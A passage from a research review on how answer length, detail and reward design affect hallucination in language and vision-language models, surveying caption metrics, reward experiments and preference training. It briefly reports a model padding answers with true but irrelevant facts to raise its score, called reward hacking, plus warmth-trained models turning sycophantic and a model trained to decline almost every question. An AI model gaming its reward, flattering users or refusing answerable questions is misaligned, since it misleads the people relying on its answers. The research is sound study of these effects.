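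The same biographies show how greater length can lead to false precision. The three shortest say that Kakru became a High Court judge in 1997. The 400-word version gives 7 March 1994, and the 500-word version says he became a permanent judge on 7 July 2000, so at least one of these dates is wrong.

### Short and long image captions

When a vision-language model describes a photograph, its facts come from what it can recognise in the picture. Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, compared short and detailed captions by two older models, using CHAIR to count the objects that captions mention but pictures don't contain. In InstructBLIP's short captions, 2–5% of the objects mentioned were absent from the picture, depending on the exact prompt, compared with 26–27% in its detailed captions.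 The share of captions with at least one absent object rose from 3–7% to about 60%.

When the other model, mPLUG-Owl, was asked for short captions, about 23% of the objects it mentioned were not in the image, compared with 24–26% when it was asked for detailed ones. It may have written at length whichever prompt it received, or it may have been unreliable at any length. Either way, the tenfold increase that some prompts produced in InstructBLIP does not hold for every model.

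A prompt that asks for detail may lead a model to write in a more imaginative style as well as at greater length. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025), in *The Devil is in the EOS*, avoided this problem by taking three models that usually wrote captions of about ten words and training them further only to lower the probability of the marker that ends a caption. The training did not favour accuracy, useful detail or any particular style. The table gives the results, with objects counted on COCO images.

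| Model | Average words | Reference objects mentioned | Mentioned objects that are absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 OPT | 11.6 → 34.3 | 48.6% → 60.8% | 2.5% → 6.2% |
| BLIP-2 T5 | 10.1 → 43.6 | 43.8% → 60.8% | 2.4% → 7.3% |
| PaliGemma | 10.3 → 23.4 | 54.9% → 57.9% | 3.8% → 4.3% |

All three models mentioned more of the objects that were there, but their error rates also rose. For every 100 objects in the reference captions, BLIP-2 T5 correctly mentioned 17 more than before and added three to four that were not there. By this rough calculation, which assumes each object is mentioned once, about 18% of the added objects were invented, compared with 2.4% in its original captions.

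So pressure to keep writing can produce both useful detail and invention, even when no judge prefers either. Most of the added objects were real. For one photograph of two children hugging, BLIP-2 T5's original caption mentioned only the children and some trees. The longer caption added lit-up houses in the background, which a human description of the picture confirms. But with longer training, hallucinations and repetition both increased.

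### Running out of things to see

Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, argue that length is not the underlying cause of these hallucinations. In captions of 500 COCO images by three older models, they found, as others had, that invented objects tend to appear late. They then gave the models less to describe, either by cropping each picture to about its central third or by putting two sentences about the picture in the prompt and asking for other details. In both tests, invented objects appeared earlier in the caption, and adding more description to the prompt made them appear earlier still.

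They attribute this partly to a tendency towards completeness. When a model has mentioned everything it recognises but the description still seems unfinished, it adds objects that would be likely in such a scene. With the woman at the bus stop, a model might mention her coat, her bag, the bench and the pavement, and then add a timetable on the wall or a late bus. If the prompt had already mentioned the coat and the bag, the model would start adding likely objects sooner.

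This closely resembles the exhaustion that Zhao and colleagues found in biographies. In both cases the model starts with what is easy to get right, then has to keep writing after the easy material runs out. However, Zheng and colleagues measured where inventions appeared, which is weaker evidence than a count of them. Removing the obvious objects from a caption moves everything after them earlier, including any errors, even if the model is no more likely to invent things than before.

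Their attempt to prevent inventions is more persuasive, and it shows that captions can become more accurate without becoming shorter or less complete. They identified objects that a model was likely to invent by adding "There is also" to a finished caption and seeing what the model wrote next, and by asking it to imagine what lay outside the frame. They then made the model less likely to name those objects while it wrote its caption. For LLaVA-1.5, under the simplest way of choosing words, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 52.2% to 41.6%. The average length barely changed, from 100.8 to 100.0, and the captions still covered about 80% of the objects in the pictures.

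### The pull of the text already written

Zheng and colleagues also blame the need for coherence. A model has to stay consistent with what it has written while adding something new, and they suggest that this conflict scatters its attention over the image. Their evidence is that the model's attention was concentrated on the relevant parts of the image when it mentioned real objects, and more diffuse when it mentioned invented ones. This links diffuse attention to invention but doesn't show that the need for coherence caused either.

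In *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2025) offer a related hypothesis, that models rely more on their own text and less on the image as a caption gets longer. They cite other researchers' finding that models pay less attention to the image in longer responses. Their own experiment tested several automatic ways of detecting invented objects, using detailed captions by the model LLaVA-NeXT in which people had already marked such objects.

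One method of detecting invented objects treats an object as suspicious if the model gave the word a low probability when writing it. Another has the model write 40 captions of the same image and treats objects that rarely recur as suspicious. Neither could detect inventions after the 192nd token, which suggests that the model tends to give late inventions a high probability and repeat them across captions. Asking the model about each object separately ("Is there a … in the photo?") was simpler and worked better. It ranked an invented object as more suspicious than a real one about 81% of the time, compared with 74% for the 40 captions, 58% for word probability and 50% for guessing.

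LLaVA-NeXT could therefore often reject an object that it had included in its own caption, so misperceiving the image was not the only cause of its errors. Two explanations fit this result equally well. Earlier text may make the model rely less on the image, or the pull towards completeness may lead it to include objects that it would reject if asked directly.

Repeated inventions are also hard to catch by comparing several descriptions of the same image. Zheng and colleagues gave models five different prompts for each image, and only about 30% of the inventions were objects that appeared in just one of the five responses.

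The idea that earlier text misleads a model seems to conflict with the results for biographies, where neither the amount of earlier text nor a planted error made much difference. The effect may differ between the two tasks. GPT-4o writes about a person from what it learned in training, while a captioning model must keep consulting the image, and following its own earlier text may be easier. The models also differ, since most of the captioning experiments used much weaker ones than GPT-4o. Planting a false first sentence in image captions and measuring the accuracy of the rest would allow a direct comparison.

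### Whether the measures exaggerate the link

Feng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?*, argue that much of the evidence linking detail to hallucination comes from a faulty measure. They had LLaVA-1.5 caption 500 COCO images and ran CHAIR on the captions. When they checked the supposed hallucinations by hand, more than 55% were false alarms.

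Some false alarms came from CHAIR's matching rules, which treat any mention of an object's name as a claim that the object is in the image. CHAIR counts a passenger when a caption mentions seats for passengers, an orange in "orange juice" and a bowl in "toilet bowl". It can even count a car when the caption says that there are no cars. Other false alarms came from the human-written reference captions, which left out objects such as a laptop's keyboard, a distant traffic light or the table under everything else. If a model correctly mentions the table, CHAIR counts the table as invented. Both problems get worse as captions become more detailed, so CHAIR would show some increase in errors even if the real error rate stayed the same.

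Feng and colleagues also found that the objects models mention later in a caption tend to be smaller. Late errors could therefore be common partly because small objects are hard to see. This is consistent with exhaustion, which also implies that the hardest material comes last, but it means that a late position need not itself cause errors.

To estimate how much this objection matters, suppose that 55% of the errors CHAIR finds in long captions are false alarms and that all those it finds in short captions are real, an assumption that favours the objection. InstructBLIP's error rate for detailed captions would fall from about 26% to 12%, still more than twice its highest rate for short ones. But the increases in the models trained not to stop would almost disappear. BLIP-2 T5's error rate would rise from 2.4% to only 3.3%, BLIP-2 OPT's would rise from 2.5% to 2.8%, and PaliGemma's would fall.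 The 55% figure comes from a different model, so this estimate is rough.

Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva warn that CHAIR probably inflates the increase in hallucination they found. They also measured hallucination with ALOHa, using more detailed reference captions and an object detector. All three models got worse on ALOHa, where higher scores are better, with PaliGemma falling from 0.616 to 0.482. Some of the increase is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

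The other part of the objection is that a better way of generating captions can add detail with few errors. Feng and colleagues accept that earlier text can mislead a model. In their example, after LLaVA-1.5 had described "several" people, its most likely count was five, but when they hid the first sentence, the count fell to four. Their method therefore has the model write several short statements about an image in parallel, so that none can influence the others. It favours statements that differ from one another, and the model then combines a selection of them into one caption.

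The researchers evaluated the method with scores they designed themselves, based on CLIP, a model that measures how well texts and images match. The recall score stands for detail and the precision score for accuracy. For LLaVA-1.5, in one version of the test, recall rose from 25.47 to 25.79 and precision from 28.31 to 28.40. For MiniGPT-4, recall rose by 0.82 but precision fell by 0.15. These differences are very small.

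Such scores may also miss errors, in which case they can't show that a method adds detail without making captions less accurate. Lee and colleagues took accurate captions and changed the relationships between objects, for instance by putting a flying feather below a cat instead of above it. On an older CLIP-based metric, the false captions scored 81.4 and the accurate ones 81.3. With LLaVA-1.5, a decoding method called VCD made almost no difference to the precision score that Feng and colleagues used. But when Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o check individual claims, on different images, VCD lowered the share of true claims from 52.8% to 44.6%.

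Lee and colleagues provide better support for the objection, although they were not defending it. They used a language model to split a caption into claims, a vision-language model to check each claim separately against the image, and the language model again to correct the caption. When LLaVA-NeXT-7B checked its own captions, the share of true claims rose from 59.9% to 72.2%. Coverage, measured as the share of detailed questions about an image that a language model could answer from the caption alone, fell only from 47.9% to 46.9%. When another model, InternVL-Chat-V1.5, checked captions by GPT-4V, the share of true claims rose from 77.1% to 82.1% with no loss of coverage.

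Detailed captions can contain fewer invented claims than they usually do, but the improvement came from checking claims one by one, which simply asking for more detail doesn't involve.

### Comparing different models

One way to study the question is to check whether models that say more are also less accurate. Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues introduced PROVE in *Trust but Verify*. It is a test with about 10,600 questions on photographs that have detailed human captions. PROVE scores each answer for helpfulness, which is a version of recall, and for truthfulness, which is a version of precision that accepts support from either the caption or the image.

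Prabhu and colleagues tested 12 models and found a correlation of only 0.1 between helpfulness and truthfulness scores. They report a "concerning tradeoff" in which more helpful models often hallucinate more, but a general trade-off would make the correlation clearly negative. The result also depends heavily on which models are included. Without the least helpful one, Qwen2-VL 2B, the published scores give a correlation of about −0.25. With so few models, neither figure is good evidence of a relationship.

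When asked for a description, GPT-4o was more helpful than LLaVA-1.5 7B but less truthful. It scored 57.6 for helpfulness and 84.5 for truthfulness, while LLaVA-1.5 7B scored 49.7 and 87.1. On more specific questions, such as the colour of a bicycle, GPT-4o was still about seven points more helpful but only one point less truthful. This pattern is consistent with open-ended requests encouraging models to add doubtful details.

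However, the truthfulness score is too imprecise for differences this small to mean much. All 12 models scored between 82 and 88, and Prabhu and colleagues found that the score overestimates truthfulness by 11% on average. In one example, the bricks at the bottom of a wall were grey. LLaVA-1.5 called them white and scored 86.4 for truthfulness. GPT-4o said they were painted white but the paint had worn off in places to show the original grey, and scored 77.9.

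By contrast, Lee and colleagues asked eight models for very detailed captions and found no trade-off between accuracy and coverage in seven of them. Among those seven, the models that covered more were generally also more accurate, from InstructBLIP, with 44% of its claims true and 30% coverage, to GPT-4V, with 79% and 53%. The exception was Idefics2-8B, which had the highest share of true claims, 85%, but only 13% coverage. Lee and colleagues conclude that it had learned to give short answers during training.

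Neither comparison can show whether detail causes errors, because the models differ in size, training data and ability to interpret images. A model that interprets images better can mention more and still make fewer mistakes, which would hide any accuracy each model loses when it writes more. Idefics2-8B may be accurate because it writes little, or because of something else in its training. Zhao and colleagues removed these differences by varying the length of answers from a single model, GPT-4o.

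## Training experiments on written answers

Asking a model for a longer answer shows how it handles writing more. To find out what a reward would teach it, researchers train several copies of the model, each with a different reward, and keep everything else the same. Any later difference between the copies then comes from the reward or from chance variation between training runs.

### Five rewards for one model

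Wang and colleagues did this with two small open models, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason). They used GRPO and the same 4,000 prompts throughout. Half of the prompts came with a document to answer from, and the other half were open questions from real chatbot conversations.

They first made a checklist for each question. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each listed the points that a rich answer should cover, and a third model merged the lists and marked each point as required or optional. The coverage score C is

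- 0.8 × (required points covered ÷ all required points), as long as a required point is missing;
- 0.8 + 0.2 × (optional points covered ÷ all optional points), once the answer covers every required point.

The grounding score G is 1 if the judge finds no unsupported or contradicted sentence in the answer, and 0 otherwise. R is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one by the original model, and 0 otherwise. F is the number of supported sentences. From these, Wang and colleagues built five rewards:

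- Grounding only: G
- Grounding and general detail: G + 0.1·log(1 + F) + 0.1·R
- Grounding and coverage: 0.5·G + 0.5·C
- Mixed: 0.5·G + 0.4·C + 0.1·R
- Coverage only: C

The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B. The first three columns of figures are averages over four sets of factual questions. A "claim" here is a factual sentence. The last column shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the model's creative writing to a fixed opponent's.

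| Reward | Fully grounded answers | Coverage | Claims per answer | Creative-writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.208 |
| Grounding only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.108 |
| Grounding and general detail | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.206 |
| Grounding and coverage | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.180 |
| Mixed | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.292 |
| Coverage only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.376 |

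Rewarding coverage alone more than doubled the number of claims and more than halved the share of fully grounded answers. The copy trained this way had the highest win rate in creative writing, so a developer choosing by that measure would pick the least grounded copy. But stories are supposed to contain invention, so the win rate doesn't show that the judge preferred false facts.

Rewarding grounding alone had the opposite effect. The model wrote fewer claims, and nearly twice as many of its answers were fully grounded. In early runs with the Llama model, answers shrank so fast under this reward that Wang and colleagues added a fixed penalty for very short ones.

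Qwen's coverage fell from 0.459 to 0.334 under the grounding reward, but most of that drop comes from one of the four test sets, biographies written without a source, where coverage fell from 0.39 to 0.04. Every trained copy scored below 0.05 on that set, including the one Wang and colleagues rewarded only for coverage, so the drop there can't be specific to the grounding reward. Coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.43 on another set and rose slightly on the remaining two. The Llama model gives better evidence that the grounding reward lowers coverage, since its coverage fell on all four sets.

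| Reward (Llama model) | Fully grounded answers | Coverage | Claims per answer | Creative-writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.206 | 0.364 | 19.4 | 0.046 |
| Grounding only | 0.512 | 0.163 | 8.6 | 0.016 |
| Mixed | 0.382 | 0.461 | 17.8 | 0.058 |
| Coverage only | 0.149 | 0.528 | 34.5 | 0.056 |

The mixed reward raised grounding and coverage in both models. It was also the only reward that improved both models on all three of grounding, creative writing and CL-bench, a separate test that scores answers against checklists. So training can make answers richer without reducing the share that are fully grounded, as long as it also rewards grounding.

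The mixed reward heavily penalizes an answer's first unsupported sentence. Suppose a question has ten required points, and an answer so far contains no unsupported sentence. Covering one more required point adds 0.4 × 0.8 ÷ 10, or 0.032, to the reward, while an unsupported sentence subtracts 0.5. If the judge credits the point whether or not the sentence is true, adding the sentence raises the expected reward only when its chance of being supported is above about 94%. Once the answer has one unsupported sentence, G is already zero, so further doubtful sentences carry no penalty, and the coverage-only reward never penalizes them at all.

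### Did each claim become less reliable?

After Qwen3-4B was trained with a reward for coverage, the share of its answers that were fully grounded fell from 0.214 to 0.097. Its answers also grew from 16 claims to 36, and longer answers tend to be fully grounded less often even when each claim is just as reliable. The fall therefore doesn't necessarily show that the reward made the model less truthful.

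By a rough calculation, the extra claims are more than enough to explain the fall in the share of fully grounded answers from 0.214 to 0.097. If claims were independent and equally reliable, a share of 0.214 at 16 claims per answer would mean that each claim has about a 91% chance of being supported (0.214^(1/16)). At 36 claims per answer, the same reliability would leave only about 0.03 of the answers fully grounded (0.91^36), roughly a third of the observed share.

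That calculation uses averages over four very different test sets. The next table repeats it separately for three of them, with both judge models. It leaves out the biographies written without a source, where almost no answer by any trained copy of Qwen3-4B was fully grounded.

| Test set | Judge | Original model | Predicted after coverage-only training | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding (questions about a supplied document) | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.457 | 0.10 | 0.271 |
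| | GPT-OSS | 0.417 | 0.07 | 0.230 |
| LongFact (open factual questions) | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.149 | 0.03 | 0.082 |
| | GPT-OSS | 0.196 | 0.03 | 0.125 |
| Biographies with a source | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.174 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| | GPT-OSS | 0.119 | 0.003 | 0.061 |

In five of the six cases, more answers were fully grounded than would be expected if reliability were constant. For the Llama model, the share of fully grounded answers is well above the expected share on all three sets when GPT-OSS is the judge, but slightly below it on all three when Gemini is.

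The formula predicts too few fully grounded answers because errors cluster in the answers to hard questions, so a result above its prediction doesn't show that claims became more reliable. For example, suppose a model's claims are 99% reliable on half of the questions and 80% reliable on the other half. At 16 claims per answer, 44% of its answers are entirely true. If reliability stayed the same at 36 claims, the share would be 35%, but the formula predicts 16%. Even if the error rate on the easier questions doubled, the share would be 24%, still above the prediction.

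So we can't tell from this experiment whether individual claims became less reliable. Wang and colleagues report that their "claim support" measure changed much less during training than grounding or coverage. But the total number of unsupported sentences very probably rose. Even if we make the favourable assumption of independence, the figures imply about 1.5 per answer before training and 2.3 after.

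### Paying for claims, checked and unchecked

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, avoids this difficulty by reporting the accuracy of individual claims. The researchers gave a long answer 1 point if every claim in it had support and 0 otherwise. They deducted up to 0.2 points for thin answers and up to 0.2 for formatting errors. The table shows how Qwen3-4B changed.

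| Test set | Claims per answer | Claims that are correct | Answers with no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | 8.5 → 4.5 | 83.6% → 92.6% | 47.1% → 82.4% |
| Biographies | 16.6 → 5.2 | 28.7% → 52.2% | 5.0% → 44.0% |
| LongFact | 22.6 → 11.2 | 89.9% → 96.2% | 38.0% → 74.7% |

Accuracy rose as the number of claims fell, and a second model, MiMo-7B, changed in the same direction on all three sets. Some of the improvement comes from refusals. The trained Qwen3-4B declined to write roughly 30% of the biographies, and an answer without claims counts as error-free. Refusing to write about obscure people also keeps the claims most likely to be wrong out of the average.

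The model dropped many true claims to reach this result. On LongFact, the figures imply that the average answer lost between nine and ten correct claims but only about two incorrect ones.

To stop answers from shrinking, Wang and colleagues tried adding a reward for the number of claims relative to the number in the original model's answer. This reward did not depend on whether the claims were true. Answers became longer late in training, but accuracy was the lowest of the methods compared on all three test sets. This is one of the most direct tests of rewarding unchecked detail. However, if "accuracy" here means the share of answers with no errors, as it usually does in the study, extra claims would lower it even if each claim were no more likely to be wrong.

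They also tried rewarding an answer when a judge, told to ignore accuracy, found it more informative than the original model's. This did not noticeably increase the number of claims. Their explanation is that the original model's longer answers contained so many hallucinations that the judge preferred the shorter, more accurate ones anyway.

Paying only for *supported* claims works differently. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the reward

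F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·R,

where T is the number of claims in the answer, F is the number with support from a web search, and R is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer. The weight λ sets how much the reward pays for detail. The table shows averages over six test sets.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate against original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
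| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| λ = 0, μ = 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Raising λ from 0 to 0.1 added about 15 supported claims and 6 unsupported ones to the average answer. The number of unsupported claims rose by more than half, but precision fell by only 1.1 points. About 29% of the added claims lacked support, compared with 27% of the claims made by the model trained without the detail term. Rewarding detail led to more false or unverifiable claims mainly because the model made more claims overall. Even the most detailed version made fewer unsupported claims than the original model.

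The reward's formula helps explain this. Without the detail term, and leaving R aside, adding a claim raises the expected reward only if the probability that it is supported exceeds F/(T + 1), which is roughly the answer's current precision. For an answer with 29 supported and 11 unsupported claims, that threshold is about 71%. With the detail term at λ = 0.1, it falls to about 62%, so some less certain claims now raise the expected reward, but a wild guess still lowers it.

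The answers became less relevant instead. When training put the highest weight on detail, a GPT-4o judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 45.7% of the time. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

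### Ordinary preference training in 2024

Researchers designed the rewards in these experiments to study accuracy. Ordinary preference training usually relies on a general judgement of which answer is better. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) examined the effect of this ordinary training on Llama-2 70B, which is now an old model.

The model first learned to imitate 3,200 answers written by people. It then wrote several answers to each of a larger set of instructions and scored them itself for how well they followed the instruction. DPO training on the resulting preferences lengthened its biographies by 22% and its answers to general instructions by 64%. The table gives the results for biographies of 183 people. The last column covers general instructions and shows how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answers over those of the ordinary preference-trained version.

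| Training | Precision | Correct claims | False claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human answers | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27.1% |
| + ordinary preferences | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50.0% |
| + factuality preferences only | 47.1% | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
| FLAME | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51.2% |

Ordinary preference training added a net 3.5 correct claims and 8.2 false ones to the average biography, so about 70% of the added claims were false, compared with 56% of claims before training. In this test, the preference for fuller answers raised both the number of false claims and their share of all claims.

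The results on the other two test sets are less clear. On 241 factual instructions from a general benchmark, false claims rose from 29.0 to 34.6 per answer, but precision also rose, from 38.6% to 41.6%. On a third set, false claims rose by only one per answer and precision fell by 1.5 points. The number of false claims rose on all three sets. Biographies depend on facts about particular people, many of them obscure, so a model may run out of reliable material sooner when writing them.

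FLAME changes both stages of training for instructions that call for facts. In the first, the model imitates its own earlier answers instead of human ones. In the second, DPO includes additional pairs in which the preferred answer has a higher share of correct claims. The resulting model was more accurate than the ordinary version, and the judge rated the two about equally.

Lin and colleagues avoided human answers because of a pilot study with the smaller Llama-2 7B. They generated biographies with the help of a retrieval system, which raised precision from 39.1% to 55.4%, then used DPO to make the model prefer these biographies to its own. The model's precision fell to 23.5%, and false claims rose from 22.0 to 34.9 per biography. When they instead took both the preferred and the rejected biographies from the model's own output and ranked them by accuracy, precision rose to 41.6%.

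This suggests that training could encourage invention even when the judge makes no mistakes. The preferred biographies were more accurate, but they contained facts that the model hadn't learned and couldn't find without the retrieval system. The model could learn to write in the style of someone who knew such facts and fill in the specifics with guesses. More careful checking by raters would not prevent this, because they would be right to prefer the retrieved biographies.

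It also makes FLAME's main experiment harder to interpret. Training on human-written answers in the first stage had already made the model's biographies less accurate. Ordinary preference training reduced accuracy further, but a general preference for detail was only one of the causes.

### What held up in a reproduction

Amatya and colleagues retrained FLAME at its original size as part of their comparison of five methods for improving factuality. They used their own reward models in place of ones the original researchers had not released, and they used a newer judge.

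Ordinary preference training again reduced accuracy. Precision fell from 53.9% to 51.6% on biographies, from 44.3% to 43.7% on factual instructions, and from 54.7% to 51.5% on the third test set. The drop on biographies was almost the same size as in the original study. FLAME again beat ordinary training on biographies, but by 2.6 points instead of the original 5.6.

The results did not support the claim that FLAME doesn't reduce helpfulness. The judge preferred FLAME's answers to those of the ordinary version only 37.7% of the time, compared with the published 51.2%. Correcting for length raised this only to 38.6%, so a preference for longer answers doesn't seem to explain the gap. Amatya and colleagues note that the substituted reward models may have contributed, and that a single training run can't identify the cause.

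The reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* has no separate term for detail in the released settings, because λ is zero. But its first term, F/(T + 1), where F is the number of true claims and T is the total number of claims, still favours longer answers. If every claim is true, an answer with one claim scores 0.5 and an answer with nine scores 0.9. True claims count towards F even if they are irrelevant.

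In one example, the trained model said it had no information about a garden designer called Diego Suarez, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil type and named some famous ones. The answer scored 0.93 for factuality. Asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84. Neither answer is confabulation as long as the added facts are true and the model admits that it doesn't know the person. Rewarding truth but not relevance encourages padding more than invention.

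Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of this model's biographies. They call the pattern reward hacking, meaning that a model raises its score without doing what the designers wanted. The reward does give credit for irrelevant facts, but their other figures give little reason to think it made them more common. The share was as high as 46% for the other methods that gave long answers, and the untrained model made irrelevant claims too. Their run also used only about a tenth of the published training, and supported claims per biography fell from 12.1 to 10.9.

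The results for KnowRL, another method in the comparison, show that an incentive in the reward formula doesn't guarantee the corresponding behaviour, which can also depend heavily on the rest of the training process. KnowRL's reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p can expect 3p − 1 points for answering, so declining is better whenever p is below two thirds. At the end of training, the model declined only about 0.2% of the time with the published learning rate and a preliminary round of imitation training. It declined 97% to 100% of the time with the learning rate in the released code, or without the preliminary round.

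### Changing the tone instead of the content

These experiments reward coverage, claims, accuracy or a general impression of quality. None tests vivid wording, and any change in style is a side effect. The closest experiments concern warmth, which, like vividness, is mainly a matter of how a model says something.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, collected 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies to sound warmer, with more empathy, informality and validation, while preserving their meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies, without using rewards.

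On questions with checkable answers, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap ranged from 4.9 points on trivia to 8.6 on medical questions, and the average grew to 11 points when the user also stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. Longer replies do not explain the extra errors. The warm models' replies were shorter than the originals', at 734 characters against 877, and adjusting for length reduced the average gap only to 7.0 points.

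To check whether further training alone was the cause, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models did about as well as the originals or better. This is fairly good evidence that something about the warm rewriting mattered, although the researchers say the two sets of replies may differ in more than warmth.

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this conclusion. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source. They also trained on the chatbot's original, unrewritten replies, a control that the earlier experiment lacked. The table shows accuracy on trivia and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

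| Model | Test | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Trivia | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | Trivia | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Trivia | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Training on the unaltered replies harmed the models at least as much as training on the warm ones in four of the six comparisons. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the harm to a mismatch between long, casual conversations and short test questions. In the other two comparisons, both on trivia, training on warm replies lowered two of the models' scores by four more points than training on unaltered replies, so tone may still have some effect.

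In the two studies' controls, training on replies rewritten in a cold tone left accuracy intact, but training on unaltered replies lowered it. GPT-4o's rewriting may have improved the cold replies in ways unrelated to tone. The studies also used different models and very different amounts of data, which may explain the disagreement instead.

Shi and colleagues then trained the same models on a smaller set of examples that resembled the test questions. When the replies in these examples were warm, accuracy on TruthfulQA was unchanged for two models and fell by two points for the third. But all three models scored lower on a test of whether they contradict their own beliefs under pressure, with Llama-3.1-8B falling from 0.50 to 0.27. Models scored higher on that test when the tone of the training replies suited the kind of question, such as a firm tone where a user states a false belief, than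 when every reply was warm.

Warmth is a poor stand-in for vividness. A warm reply may be wrong because it avoids contradicting the user, but a vivid description of a woman checking her watch involves no such pressure. These tests also count wrong answers to short questions, not invented details in long answers. To isolate vividness, researchers would need pairs of texts that make exactly the same claims, one plain and one vivid. They could train one copy of a model to prefer the vivid texts and another to prefer the plain ones, then count the unsupported claims each copy makes when writing about something new.

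## Training experiments on image captions

Checking a caption against its picture is much easier than checking a biography of an obscure person. Invention should therefore be easier to discourage in captions, as long as the judge compares the caption with the picture and the reward depends on the result, but the earliest training methods met neither condition.

### From caption scores to corrections by people

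Rohrbach and colleagues tested five models and found that training for CIDEr, which only compares a caption with human-written ones, made three of them mention absent objects more often. They suggest that CIDEr penalises invented objects too lightly, so a model can score higher while inventing more of them. *Let there be a clock on the beach* (2021) found the same pattern in later experiments. Giving the models a list of object labels along with the image reduced hallucination, so poor recognition was probably also part of the problem.

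*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023) introduced LLaVA-RLHF, a vision-language model trained with RLHF. Its reward model learned from about 10,000 human comparisons of whole answers. In preliminary runs, the reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations, so the researchers also gave it written descriptions of each image. They noticed that models trained with RLHF often wrote longer answers.

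Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, argued that comparing whole answers gives poor feedback because each of two long answers may have its own merits and mistakes. They asked annotators to correct the false parts of about 1,400 answers and leave the rest alone. The corrected answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections, most often to objects (41%), positions (20%) and numbers (17%). They then used a variant of DPO to make the model prefer each corrected answer to its original, giving the corrected words five times the weight of the others. The two answers in a pair were identical apart from the corrections, so the model could not learn to prefer a longer or more engaging style from them.

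The table compares both models with their predecessors. In the last column, GPT-4 scores answers to questions that require reasoning about an image.

| Model | Detailed descriptions with an absent object | Answers with any hallucination (human check) | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 63.0% | 80.8% | 96.3 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 38.1% | 72.6% | 111.4 |
| Muffin (starting point for RLHF-V) | 50.5% | 74.7% | 97.7 |
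| RLHF-V | 12.2% | 55.5% | 91.6 |
| GPT-4V | 13.6% | 45.9% | 106.7 |

LLaVA-RLHF hallucinated less than LLaVA, so these results don't show that general preference feedback made it invent more. It hallucinated far more than GPT-4V but had a higher reasoning score. Yu and colleagues describe its answers to short questions as "far more engaging", but say their long additions could be less reasonable or relevant. Asked about a photograph of a dog watching television, RLHF-V described the dog, the floor and the screen. LLaVA-RLHF also reported two people, two remote controls, a chair and a bowl, "possibly for the dog's food or water".

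The two projects used different starting models, so Yu and colleagues made the test fairer by replacing their own data with 2,200 of LLaVA-RLHF's comparisons. They found that 200 corrections reduced hallucination about as much as all 2,200 comparisons. However, corrections account for only part of RLHF-V's improvement over Muffin. Fine-tuning on short questions and answers about images, without any corrections, lowered the share of answers with a hallucination from 74.7% to 65.1%, half of the total reduction.

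Yu and colleagues also report that RLHF-V was less prone to adding objects that typically belong in a scene. They measured how often models invented each of ten common objects, both across all images and in scenes where those objects are typical. LLaVA-RLHF's rate was 23.7% across all images and 34.5% in living rooms, compared with 5.5% and 8.0% for RLHF-V. RLHF-V invented objects much less often overall, but both models' rates rose by the same proportion in living rooms, about 45%.

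The corrections don't seem to have reduced errors by making models leave things out. Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025), in *MCM-DPO*, trained LLaVA-1.6 on the same correction data. With ordinary DPO, its hallucination rate on the AMBER benchmark fell from 48.6% to 38.9%, while its coverage of the objects in the images stayed at 61.0%. With their own method, which also teaches the model to distinguish the right image from an altered one, the rate fell to 27.9% and coverage was 61.2%.

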